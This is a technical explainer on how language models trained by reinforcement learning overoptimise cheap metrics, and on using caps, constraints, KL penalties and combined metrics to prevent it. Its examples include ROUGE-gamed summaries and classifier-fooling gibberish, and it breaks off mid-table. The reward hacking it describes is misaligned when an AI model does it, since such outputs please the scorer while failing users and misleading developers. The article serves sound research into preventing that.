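# Capping, constraining and combining cheap reward metrics to prevent overoptimisation

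## How training on a cheap metric works, and the three alternatives to maximising it

Developers often refine a language model after its main training by reinforcement learning. The model writes some text, a scoring rule gives the text a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely. The score may come from people, from a large model that imitates their judgements, or from a cheap metric, which a program computes from the output at almost no cost. Examples of cheap metrics are a sentiment classifier's probability for "positive", a readability formula, word overlap with a reference text, and length. Each captures a small part of what makes a text good, and training that maximises one of them often produces gamed outputs, which are texts that score high on the metric but don't serve the purpose for which developers chose it.

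Researchers have tried three alternatives to simply maximising a metric: capping the reward at a target level, treating the metric as a requirement while optimising something else, and combining several metrics in one reward. Each changes one part of the same training loop.

### The training loop

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output, and practitioners call it the policy in this role. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the training loop. The trainer draws a batch of prompts from a dataset, the policy samples an output for each, the scorer gives each complete output a single number, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters. The changed policy then receives the next batch. Because the scorer rates only complete outputs, the score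 doesn't show which words contributed to it.

An early experiment illustrates the scale of this training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) had a model add 24 tokens to book excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews scored how positive the result was. One training run used two million outputs in batches of 1,024, which meant nearly two thousand rounds of sampling and scoring.

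Most experiments on this subject update the model with one of two algorithms. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which usually trains a second network to predict the expected score. An output's advantage is how far its actual score lies above or below that prediction, and PPO makes the output more or less probable accordingly. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which calculates the advantage without a second network. It samples a group of outputs to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

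If four outputs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 on a sentiment classifier, their GRPO advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Four outputs that score 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99 get the same advantages. So the pressure towards higher scores does not fade as the policy nears the top of the scale, where the remaining differences may have little to do with how positive a text is.

### Keeping the policy near its starting point

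The usual safeguard is a charge for drifting away from the starting model. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of that model, the reference model, and replaces the score r(x, y) of output y to prompt x with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model and β a coefficient that the trainer sets. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when they agree and grows large when the policy favours texts that the reference model makes improbable. The whole charge is the KL penalty. If the policy has made some output a thousand times more probable than it was, the logarithm is 6.9, and at β = 0.1 the output loses 0.69 points, most of what a classifier probability could ever earn it.

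Ziegler and colleagues explained that the penalty keeps the outputs varied and holds the policy in the region where the score is still valid. In their sentiment task, the classifier rated only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback use such a penalty as of 2026.

Early stopping is even simpler. The trainer ends the run before the text deteriorates, or goes back to a copy of the policy saved before it did. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the KL penalty affected quality in much the same way as early stopping. They also warned against using KL divergence to measure damage, because a small, targeted change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially while the divergence stays low.

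### A summariser trained on word overlap

Gaming of this kind predates today's chat models. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Their metric was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

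They first trained the network in the ordinary supervised way, to predict the next word of the human summaries. From there they continued with ROUGE-L as the reward. At each step the network wrote one summary by sampling and another by always taking the most probable word, and the update made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L. A third version mixed the two objectives:

L_mixed = γ L_reward + (1 − γ) L_supervised, with γ = 0.9984.

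The lopsided γ partly makes up for the different sizes of the two losses, so it does not mean the supervised part was negligible. For 100 test articles, five crowd workers then rated each summary's readability and relevance from 1 to 10, without knowing which system had written it.

| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
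| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only model gained 3.6 points of ROUGE-L but lost more than two and a half points of readability. Relevance fell too, so the extra overlap did not improve coverage of the article. Raters complained most often about short, broken-off sentences towards the end. One summary of a motor-racing report contained the fragments "Lewis Hamilton has." and "To lead 2,000 laps." and still scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the supervised model's version. A stray word can raise the score if it also occurs in the reference, and ROUGE does not penalise bad grammar. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped in mid-sentence.

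The mixed objective restored readability and kept part of the ROUGE gain. Its supervised term keeps the model close to human text, much as a KL penalty keeps a policy close to its reference model. The size of its improvement over supervised training is less certain, because the gap between 6.76 and 7.04 is small and the paper gives no margin of error. High ratings also don't guarantee accuracy. For example, the mixed model's summary of the racing report describes Button as a "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which the article does not support. The abstract oddly pairs the reward-only model's ROUGE score of 41.16 with the mixed model's human ratings.

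### Why gaming shows only on a held-out measure

The training curve rose during the reward-only run, just as it would have if the summaries had been improving. Training optimises the metric, so a rise can reflect either real progress or gaming. Telling them apart requires a held-out measure, meaning a judge or metric that is not part of the reward.

Gao and colleagues demonstrated the pattern by replacing human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model (a network that predicts which of two answers people prefer). They used its labels to train smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained the policy against one of the small models. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose to a peak and then fell. Overoptimisation is this last stage, when the metric still rises but the quality it stands for falls. The proxy point is the metric's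 value when that quality peaks.

A held-out measure can miss overoptimisation if it shares the reward's flaws. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 were not part of the reward in the summarisation experiment, but both went up anyway because, like ROUGE-L, they don't measure grammar. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) argues that using ROUGE as both reward and evaluation metric probably amplifies its flaws. Human evaluation can have a similar problem. Ziegler and colleagues thought it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labellers whose preferences had supplied its reward, since the model might have learned that group's quirks. A measure also becomes less independent once a trainer uses it to choose β, a cap or a stopping point, because the choice then favours settings that benefit from the measure's errors.

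### Measuring fluency and diversity

Experimenters mostly want to know how fluent and diverse a model's text is after such training. Fluency is how natural and grammatical the text is, and diversity is how much the outputs differ from one another.

Human ratings are the most direct test of fluency and the most expensive. A cheaper way is to ask another language model, as Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, did when they had a 70-billion-parameter chat model rate how human-like each text was. That judge is itself an imperfect scorer. Cheapest of all is perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

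exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) ),

with the probabilities taken from some fixed language model. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Low values suggest ordinary, well-formed language.

Low perplexity also occurs when text is stuck in a loop. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues used GPT-2 to search for highly probable continuations of a story about unicorns, and the output repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. They concluded that good text has a perplexity close to that of human writing, and that a lower value is no improvement. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) also reported "surprisingly low" perplexity for looping text.

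The simplest measure of diversity is Distinct-n, which *ReviewAgents* (2025) defines as the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number. "The film was great the film was great" contains seven word pairs, four of them different, so its Distinct-2 is 0.57. A low value points to looping within a single text, or to stock phrases across a pool of outputs. Self-BLEU compares whole outputs by averaging each one's overlap with the others, measured by BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation. A lower Self-BLEU means more diversity. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) explains that other similarity scores can replace BLEU.

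Random words score very well on both measures. Holtzman and colleagues found that sampling from GPT-2's full distribution gave varied text that was close to gibberish. Researchers therefore rarely rely on diversity measures alone, according to the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), which also warns that the share of distinct words falls as a text gets longer. Training on a metric often changes the length of the outputs, so a drop in Distinct-n may only mean that they got longer. Outputs to different prompts differ partly because the prompts do, so repeated samples from one prompt give a stricter test of diversity.

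### The three alternatives as formulas

Plain maximisation looks for the policy with the highest average score E[r(x, y)]. A cap replaces the score of each output by

min( r(x, y), c ),

so that anything above the ceiling c earns no more than c. With c = 0.95, the four outputs that scored between 0.97 and 0.99 would all receive 0.95. Their GRPO advantages would be zero, and the metric would exert no further pull on that prompt.

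A target reward goes further and takes points away for overshooting:

−( r(x, y) − r* )²,

where r* is the chosen score. Rita and colleagues set r* separately for each prompt, as the score of a text that a person had written for it. A thermostat works on the same principle. In Lambert's version it earns one point while the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise, so an overheated room is as bad as a cold one.

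A cap resembles reward clipping, which forces scores into a fixed or moving interval before the algorithm uses them. Both are very different from the clipping in PPO, which applies to the ratio between a token's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that produced the sample. PPO clips this ratio to an interval such as 0.8 to 1.2, so once a token in a high-scoring output has become 20 per cent more probable, a further increase brings no gain in that round. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, this limits the incentive but puts no hard bound on the ratio or on the KL divergence. Each round starts from the latest policy, so ten rounds at 20 per cent each make a token about six times as probable. A gamed output also keeps its full score throughout.

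A constraint gives the metric a different job:

maximise E[ q(x, y) ] subject to E[ r(x, y) ] ≥ τ.

Here q is what training is really meant to improve, and τ is a threshold that the average of the metric must reach. The condition may also be an upper limit or an equality. A cap applies to every output, whereas a constraint applies to the average, so if half the outputs score 1.0 and half 0.8, they satisfy a threshold of 0.9. The usual method maximises E[q] + λ(E[r] − τ) and adjusts the weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, during training, raising it while the average is below τ and lowering it once the average is above. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β similarly in some runs, raising it when the KL divergence was above a chosen value and lowering it when the divergence was below, by at most 2 per cent at a time. One argument for constraints, which Schulman and colleagues made about limits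 on the size of policy updates, is that a single fixed penalty weight seldom suits different problems, or even the whole course of one.

Combining metrics means computing the reward from several scores,

R(x, y) = f( r₁(x, y), …, r_k(x, y) ),

where f is the aggregation rule. Common choices are a weighted sum, a product and a minimum, and they can disagree about which text is better. Take one output that scores 1.0 for sentiment and 0.2 for grammar, and another that scores 0.6 on both. An equally weighted sum rates them the same. The product prefers the balanced output, by 0.36 to 0.20, and the minimum prefers it by 0.6 to 0.2.

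The alternatives can also be combined. For summarisation, Rita and colleagues built one target reward from a preference score and another from length, put the two on a common scale and added them.

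## Theory: what a cap or a constraint does to the best policy for one metric

For any reward and any β, a short formula gives the exact policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective. Putting a capped reward into that formula shows how the cap changes the best policy. A real training run may never reach this policy, so the formula doesn't predict what training will produce.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

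Fix one prompt, and write π(y) for the probability of output y. The trainer wants to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ],

where the probabilities must sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution step by step. A multiplier ν takes care of the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and at the optimum the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

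r(y) − β log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − β + ν = 0.

Since β and ν are the same for every output, log π(y) equals log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy is the reference model with every output reweighted by the exponential of its score. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula to statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s, and remarks that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it.

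For two outputs a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β ).

The odds between two texts depend on how likely each is under the reference model and on the difference between their scores. A smaller β makes the score difference affect the odds more.

### Three reviews

Suppose the prompt asks for a film review and the metric is a sentiment classifier's probability for "positive". The reference model writes a lukewarm review 60 per cent of the time, which scores 0.2, and a sincere positive review 39.9 per cent of the time, which scores 0.8. The other 0.1 per cent of the time it writes gibberish praise, a string of superlatives with no grammar, which scores 1.0. Readers would give the lukewarm and sincere reviews the same scores as the classifier, but would give the gibberish 0.

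The gibberish scores 0.2 points higher than the sincere review. At β = 0.05 this difference multiplies the gibberish's odds by e⁴, or about 55. The sincere review was 399 times as likely to begin with, so the gibberish makes up 12 per cent of the outputs. At β = 0.02 the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the gibberish makes up 98 per cent. The two texts are equally likely at β ≈ 0.033.

A developer who tested the classifier on ordinary outputs would find little wrong with it, because its average error on the reference model's texts is only 0.001. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar model, in which a surrogate score overrates a small set of bad outputs. They prove that finding the error with expert labels on ordinary samples is very inefficient. If the bad outputs have total probability ε and come in K varieties, the number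 of labels needed grows roughly as (K/ε) log K. In their experiments, on clinical notes and on a task about sycophancy, the gaming persisted when the score was corrected with labels on ordinary samples, but decreased when the labels were on samples closer to what the optimised policy would write.

### Putting in the cap

With a cap, the formula becomes

π_c(y) = π_ref(y) exp( min(r(y), c)/β ) / Z_c.

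Every output that scores c or more now gets the same factor, exp(c/β). Divide all the weights by this factor, which doesn't change the policy. An output at or above the cap then has the weight π_ref(y), and an output below it has the weight π_ref(y) exp( −(c − r(y))/β ). As β goes to 0, the weights below the cap vanish and those above it stay put. What remains is

π_c(y) → π_ref(y) / P_ref(r ≥ c) for outputs that score at least c, and 0 for all others,

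where P_ref(r ≥ c) is the probability that the reference model's output reaches the cap. In other words, the policy becomes the reference model restricted to texts that pass. Its KL divergence from the reference model is the average of log[ π_c(y)/π_ref(y) ], and since this ratio is 1/P_ref(r ≥ c) for every passing text, the divergence is −log P_ref(r ≥ c).

Without the cap, the same limit leaves only the texts with the highest score. In the example, these are all gibberish, and the divergence is −log 0.001 = 6.9. With a cap at 0.8, the passing texts have a total probability of 0.4, so the divergence never exceeds −log 0.4 = 0.92, however small β becomes.

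| Reward | Lukewarm | Sincere | Gibberish | Average score | Average mark from readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| No cap, β = 0.1 | 0.4% | 97.8% | 1.8% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| No cap, β = 0.05 | 0% | 88.0% | 12.0% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| No cap, β = 0.02 | 0% | 1.8% | 98.2% | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Cap at 0.9, β = 0.05 | 0% | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Cap at 0.9, β = 0.02 | 0% | 72.9% | 27.1% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
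| Cap at 0.8, β = 0.05 or 0.02 | 0% | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The uncapped rows show the usual pattern of overoptimisation. As β falls, the score keeps rising, while the readers' mark peaks at about 0.78 and then collapses. With the cap at the proxy point, about 0.80, lowering β from 0.05 to 0.02 no longer does any harm.

The restricted policy also preserves diversity, because it keeps the relative frequencies of the texts that pass. In practice, the "sincere review" in the example would be thousands of different reviews with slightly different scores. If the reference model writes two of them equally often, and one scores 0.80 and the other 0.83, then at β = 0.02 the best policy without a cap writes the higher-scoring one 4.5 times as often, although the difference in score probably doesn't matter to a reader. With a cap at 0.8, the best policy writes both equally often. The theory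 therefore predicts that a capped policy loses only the variety among texts that score below the cap.

A pass/fail reward, which gives 1 if a text passes and 0 otherwise, has the same limit. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this limit the filtered model and proves that, among all policies that produce only passing texts, it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. A capped score differs from a pass/fail reward below the threshold, where it still ranks a text scoring 0.7 above one scoring 0.3.

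### How high the cap can go

In the limit as β goes to 0, a cap at 0.9 is as bad as no cap. The sincere review scores only 0.8, so gibberish is the only text that reaches 0.9, and the policy writes nothing else. At a given β above 0, the cap does reduce the share of gibberish. It halves gibberish's lead over the sincere review from 0.2 to 0.1, which has the same effect on the odds between them as doubling β. At β = 0.02, gibberish therefore makes up 27 per cent of outputs, compared with 98 per cent without a cap. Halving β to 0.01 brings it back to 98 per cent.

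So the cap c has to be a score that good text can reach. A developer can check this before training by scoring some known good texts. If most of them score below c, the cap is too high. The top of the metric's scale is a poor guide to where to set the cap, since good reviews seldom get a classifier's maximum score.

Setting the cap too low does much less harm than setting it too high. A cap of 0.5 leads to the same restricted policy as a cap of 0.8, because no text in the example scores between the two, but the policy approaches it more slowly as β falls. At β = 0.1, the lukewarm review still makes up about 7 per cent of outputs under the lower cap, compared with 0.4 per cent under the higher one. In practice, some mediocre texts will score between 0.5 and 0.8, and the lower cap lets them through. With a cap of 0.2 or lower, every text passes, so the best policy is the reference model, with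 no improvement.

With a pass/fail reward, a threshold out of reach has a different effect. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that if the reference model never succeeds at a prompt, the best policy for that prompt is the reference model itself. A policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference model can't generate a text to which that model gives zero probability, so every such policy gets a reward of 0 and the reference model has the lowest KL penalty. Language models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, but one that turns up once in a billion samples won't influence training either. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) studies the related method of imitating only attempts whose total reward exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold can bring more improvement up to a point, after which performance may fall because very high totals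 can reflect luck.

### A threshold on the average score

With the simplest kind of constraint, the trainer looks for the policy closest to the reference model whose average score is at least τ:

minimise KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[r] ≥ τ.

It may seem that this would hold the metric at a moderate level and so discourage extreme texts. It turns out to have the same solutions as the ordinary KL penalty. Dymetman's note on exponential families contains a short proof. Let p be the policy proportional to π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y)), with λ chosen so that its average score is exactly τ. Then for any policy q,

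KL(q ‖ π_ref) = KL(q ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ π_ref) + λ ( E_q[r] − τ ).

If q meets the threshold, the last term is zero or positive. KL(q ‖ p) is never negative, and is zero only when q and p are the same. So no policy that meets the threshold is closer to the reference model than p, which is the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1/λ.

The average score of p rises steadily with λ, so each threshold between the reference model's average and the maximum corresponds to one value of β. A developer can more easily say what average sentiment a product needs than what β should be. But the constraint doesn't change the shape of the policy, so a text that scores 1.0 gets a larger boost than one that scores 0.8, whatever the threshold.

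In the example, a threshold of 0.8 corresponds to β ≈ 0.107. The policy writes 97.9 per cent sincere reviews, 0.5 per cent lukewarm ones and 1.6 per cent gibberish, which is more than six times as much gibberish as under the cap at 0.8. Each gibberish review scores 0.2 points above the threshold, which offsets part of the shortfall of a lukewarm one. A policy of sincere reviews alone would also average 0.8, but its KL divergence is 0.919, against 0.897 for the mixture. The mixture is optimal because of this difference of 0.02, and what the texts are like does not enter the calculation.

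Setting the threshold too high is worse still. To average 0.9, any policy over these three texts has to write gibberish at least half the time, because the sincere review scores only 0.8. A constraint on the *share* of outputs that score at least 0.8 would instead count all passing texts equally, so the best policy raises their probabilities by the same factor. If the required share is 100 per cent, the best policy is again the restricted policy.

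Constraints are more useful when something else is being optimised as well. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study the problem of maximising one reward r₁, with a KL penalty, while the average of another, r₂, stays above a minimum. Their solution is

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) exp( ( r₁(y) + λ r₂(y) ) / β ),

where λ is the multiplier that training has to find. If r₁ alone already carries r₂ past its minimum, λ is zero and the metric exerts no pull at all. This is a real advantage over a fixed weight. While the constraint does bind, though, r₂ enters the formula as an ordinary reward without a ceiling, and gibberish earns its full score. Latham and Moharrami themselves stress that their guarantee concerns an average over a fixed set of prompts, and that it promises nothing about a single prompt or response. They also assume that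 some policy clears the minimum with room to spare. For a cheap metric this assumption is weaker than it sounds, because a policy of gibberish could satisfy it.

### How much harm a capped policy can do

Under the cap at 0.8, gibberish rose from 0.1 to 0.25 per cent of the outputs, a factor of 2.5. The same factor limits every kind of harm. In the capped formula, no output's weight exceeds π_ref(y) exp(c/β), and Z_c is at least P_ref(r ≥ c) exp(c/β), because the passing texts alone contribute that much. Dividing one by the other gives

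π_c(y) ≤ π_ref(y) / P_ref(r ≥ c)

for every output and every β. If h(y) measures any harm that is never negative, its average therefore obeys

E_capped[h] ≤ E_ref[h] / P_ref(r ≥ c).

In the example, P_ref(r ≥ 0.8) is 0.4, so harm can increase by a factor of at most 2.5. This bound holds even if the developer doesn't know what the harmful texts look like. With the cap at 0.9, the factor is 1,000, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

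Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proved a bound of this kind for a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of its options instead of taking the best one. The options come from a trusted source, such as human behaviour, and the agent ranks them by an imperfect objective. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer takes each option at most 1/q times as often as the source would, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the source's. In the limit of small β, a capped policy is a quantilizer whose source is the reference model and whose q is P_ref(r ≥ c).

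Unlike a quantilizer, which fixes q, a cap fixes the score and lets q vary from prompt to prompt. If the prompt is the opening of a furious review, perhaps one continuation in ten thousand scores 0.8, and harm on that prompt could grow ten-thousandfold. Setting the cap separately for each prompt would avoid this, for example at the score that the best 40 per cent of the reference model's outputs reach.

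Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains when the guarantee holds. He splits an option's true value into the score and a hidden remainder, and assumes that the remainder averages at least −k when the trusted source chooses. If the score is never below the true value, the quantilizer achieves a true value of at least its average score minus k/q. No other strategy that keeps within the same factor 1/q has a better guarantee. For the three reviews, k is 0.001, since one output in a thousand is gibberish that the classifier overrates by a full point. The guarantee is therefore 0.8005 − 0.0025 = 0.798, which equals the capped policy's true value.

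Gaming produces texts that score too high, so the assumption fits it well. But metrics can also score texts too low. A good review full of irony may score 0.3, and a cap at 0.8 removes it. Carey proves that if scores can be too low by any amount but too high only by a limited amount, the best guarantee comes from either plain maximisation or imitating the source, never from a quantilizer in between. If the errors are unlimited in both directions, only imitation has a guarantee.

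Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments: a car on a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game. In all three, quantilizers that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations earned more true reward than agents trained to maximise the faulty score. Only the strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation, and only with the robot. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers learned from limited samples, so they only approximated the policy that the theorem describes.

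### Scores without a ceiling

A classifier probability can't exceed 1, but other metrics, such as a raw length count, have no maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely for such metrics. The paper treats the score as true quality plus an error. The penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability that the error exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

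Their construction is simple. Pick a high score t, and raise the total probability of texts above t to m/t. These texts score more than t, so the average score rises by about m or more. The KL divergence is roughly

(m/t) log [ (m/t) / P_ref(r > t) ],

and with a heavy tail this goes to 0 as t grows. Suppose the reference model's output exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1 per cent of the time gains 10 points on average, at a divergence of 0.15. To gain the same 10 points from scores above a million, it needs such texts only once in 100,000 outputs, and the divergence falls to 0.0003. If scores above t had probability e^(−t) instead, the logarithm would grow about as fast as t, and the charge would never go away.

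The policy in this construction is almost indistinguishable from the reference model and hardly any better, yet its average reward can be arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They allow that training may instead find a different kind of high-reward policy, depending on its dynamics. They also examined two openly available reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed.

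A bounded score rules out the catastrophe. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in the average score to √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.0003 can raise the average by at most 0.012 points. Capping an unbounded metric limits the gain from high scores in the same way. This is a strong reason to cap any metric without a natural ceiling, but a cap does nothing to prevent ordinary overoptimisation. The scores of the three reviews were already bounded, and gibberish still reached 98 per cent.

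It also matters that the cap applies to each output's reward rather than to the average. Kwa and colleagues consider a trainer who squashes the average reward into a bounded range. Once the average is high, the policy can gain only by lowering its KL divergence, which it does by relying on ever rarer and more extreme texts. A constraint on the average of a heavy-tailed metric has the same weakness, because a handful of absurd outputs can satisfy it while the rest stay as they were. A developer who wants to constrain such a metric would do better to cap it for each output first.

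Another theorem by Kwa and colleagues is relevant to where to put the cap. It concerns the average quality of outputs that score at least t, which is the quality of the restricted policy with c = t. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, this average falls back to the reference model's as t goes to infinity, because the texts that pass a very high threshold are mostly those with very large errors. If the error is still independent but has a light enough tail, the average can grow without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think its failure explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. Gibberish praise violates it too, since the texts with the largest error are also the worst.

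Clipping discards useful information when extreme scores reflect real differences in value. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose reward is clipped beyond some profit or loss, which leaves it no incentive to seek larger gains or avoid ruinous losses. For cheap text metrics the harm is probably small, because few readers want a review to be far more positive than an ordinary positive one.

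### When to stop

A developer still needs a way to find the right level without knowing the true quality. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule that needs only a bound on how wrong the metric can be. They worked with small artificial decision problems, such as grids and trees, in which they could compute everything.

They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in that space. Training on the metric moves the policy in the metric's direction. As long as the angle between the metric and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the first stretch improves both. When the path hits a face of the solid it has to turn and run along it, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward. The metric also rises more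 slowly after each turn. Their rule is to stop as soon as

(gain in the metric) / (distance moved) < sin θ × ‖R‖,

where ‖R‖ is the length of the metric's reward vector and θ is the largest angle that the developer believes possible. Up to that point, no true reward within the angle θ can have fallen.

In 30,400 runs with metrics of varying accuracy, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops when *any* true reward within the angle θ might begin to fall, and the actual one would usually have kept rising. If the developer underestimates θ, the rule may give no protection.

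The rule shows that the metric's rate of improvement is useful information, which a fixed cap ignores, but it would be hard to apply to language models. In the three-review example, the classifier and the readers agree on 99.9 per cent of the reference model's texts, yet the angle between their scores is 88 degrees because the geometry gives rare and common texts equal weight. At that angle, the rule guarantees almost no improvement. A cap combined with a KL penalty does better here because the penalty depends on how rare the gibberish was under the reference model.

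### What the formulas leave out

The results for caps rely on the KL term. Some recent training methods drop it, and without it every policy that writes only passing texts earns exactly c, whether those texts are gibberish or sincere reviews. Dymetman's paper on binary rewards likewise points out that, under a pass/fail reward with no KL term, every policy that gives only correct answers scores the same, whether it repeats one answer or produces the full variety. Without a KL penalty, the metric stops pushing a capped run once its samples pass, but nothing pulls the policy back if it has already drifted or if another part of the reward pushes it further.

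A cap also doesn't help against a gamed text that scores the same as a good one. A target reward, which takes points away for overshooting, does better in the example, but only because the gibberish overshoots. With the target at 0.8 and β = 0.02, gibberish falls to about 0.03 per cent, below its share in the reference model. If the gibberish had fewer superlatives, so that the classifier gave it 0.8, it would earn the full reward under either a cap or a target. The KL penalty can keep such a text rare if it was rare in the reference model, but no transformation of the score can distinguish it from a sincere review with the same score.

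Training may also fail to reach the best policy. The formula allows any probabilities, but a network with limited capacity can produce only some of them, and the best policy it can produce may look quite different. Dymetman illustrates this with five outputs, three of them valid. One candidate policy nearly matches the restricted policy and gives a valid output 93 per cent of the time. Another puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single valid output and gives a valid output 98 per cent of the time. Calculating the two KL divergences shows that the concentrated policy scores higher on the objective once β drops below about 0.064. If the network could represent only these two policies, lowering β past that point would sharply reduce diversity, even though the best policy under the formula preserves it.

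The training algorithm can also change the reward. Suppose a GRPO group contains seven sincere reviews and one piece of gibberish. Without a cap, the gibberish gets an advantage of about +2.6. A cap at 0.9 halves its lead over the reviews, but it also halves the group's standard deviation, which GRPO divides by, so the advantage is still +2.6. Only a cap at 0.8 or lower brings it to zero. Such groups are uncommon at first, since a batch of 1,024 outputs from the reference model would contain about one piece of gibberish. A short run may end before the policy produces any. A run of two million outputs, like that of Ziegler and colleagues, would produce it about 2,000 times even if the policy never changed.

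## Theory: what combining several metrics can and cannot fix

No cap or target on a sentiment score can separate a sincere review from gibberish with the same score, but a second metric can if it measures something the gibberish lacks. For example, a fluency classifier might give 0.9 to both the lukewarm and the sincere review, and 0.1 to the gibberish. How much the second metric helps depends on the aggregation rule, because some rules let a high score on one metric make up for a low score on another.

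### Four aggregation rules

The weighted sum is by far the most popular way to combine several objectives in reinforcement learning, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). It lets metrics compensate for each other at a fixed rate. With equal weights, a 0.1 gain in sentiment offsets a 0.1 drop in fluency, however low fluency already is.

Multiplying the scores makes a low score harder to compensate for the lower it gets. If fluency halves, sentiment has to double to keep the product the same. A text with a fluency of 0.1 can't get a product above 0.1 if no score exceeds 1, and a score of zero makes the product zero whatever the other scores are.

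If the reward is the minimum of several metrics, it equals the worst score, and improving any other metric does not raise it. The metrics also need to be on comparable scales. If one is a school grade from 1 to 12 and the other a probability, the probability will almost always be the smaller number, and the grade will then have no influence.

The last rule sets thresholds in order of priority. In *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent discards every action that misses the threshold for the first objective and chooses among the rest by the second. With a fluency threshold of 0.8, the rule rejects a text that scores 0.79, however positive its sentiment. The drawback is that a tiny difference in fluency can decide the outcome, so a sincere review that scores 0.79 loses to a lukewarm one that scores 0.80.

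| Text | Sentiment | Fluency | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
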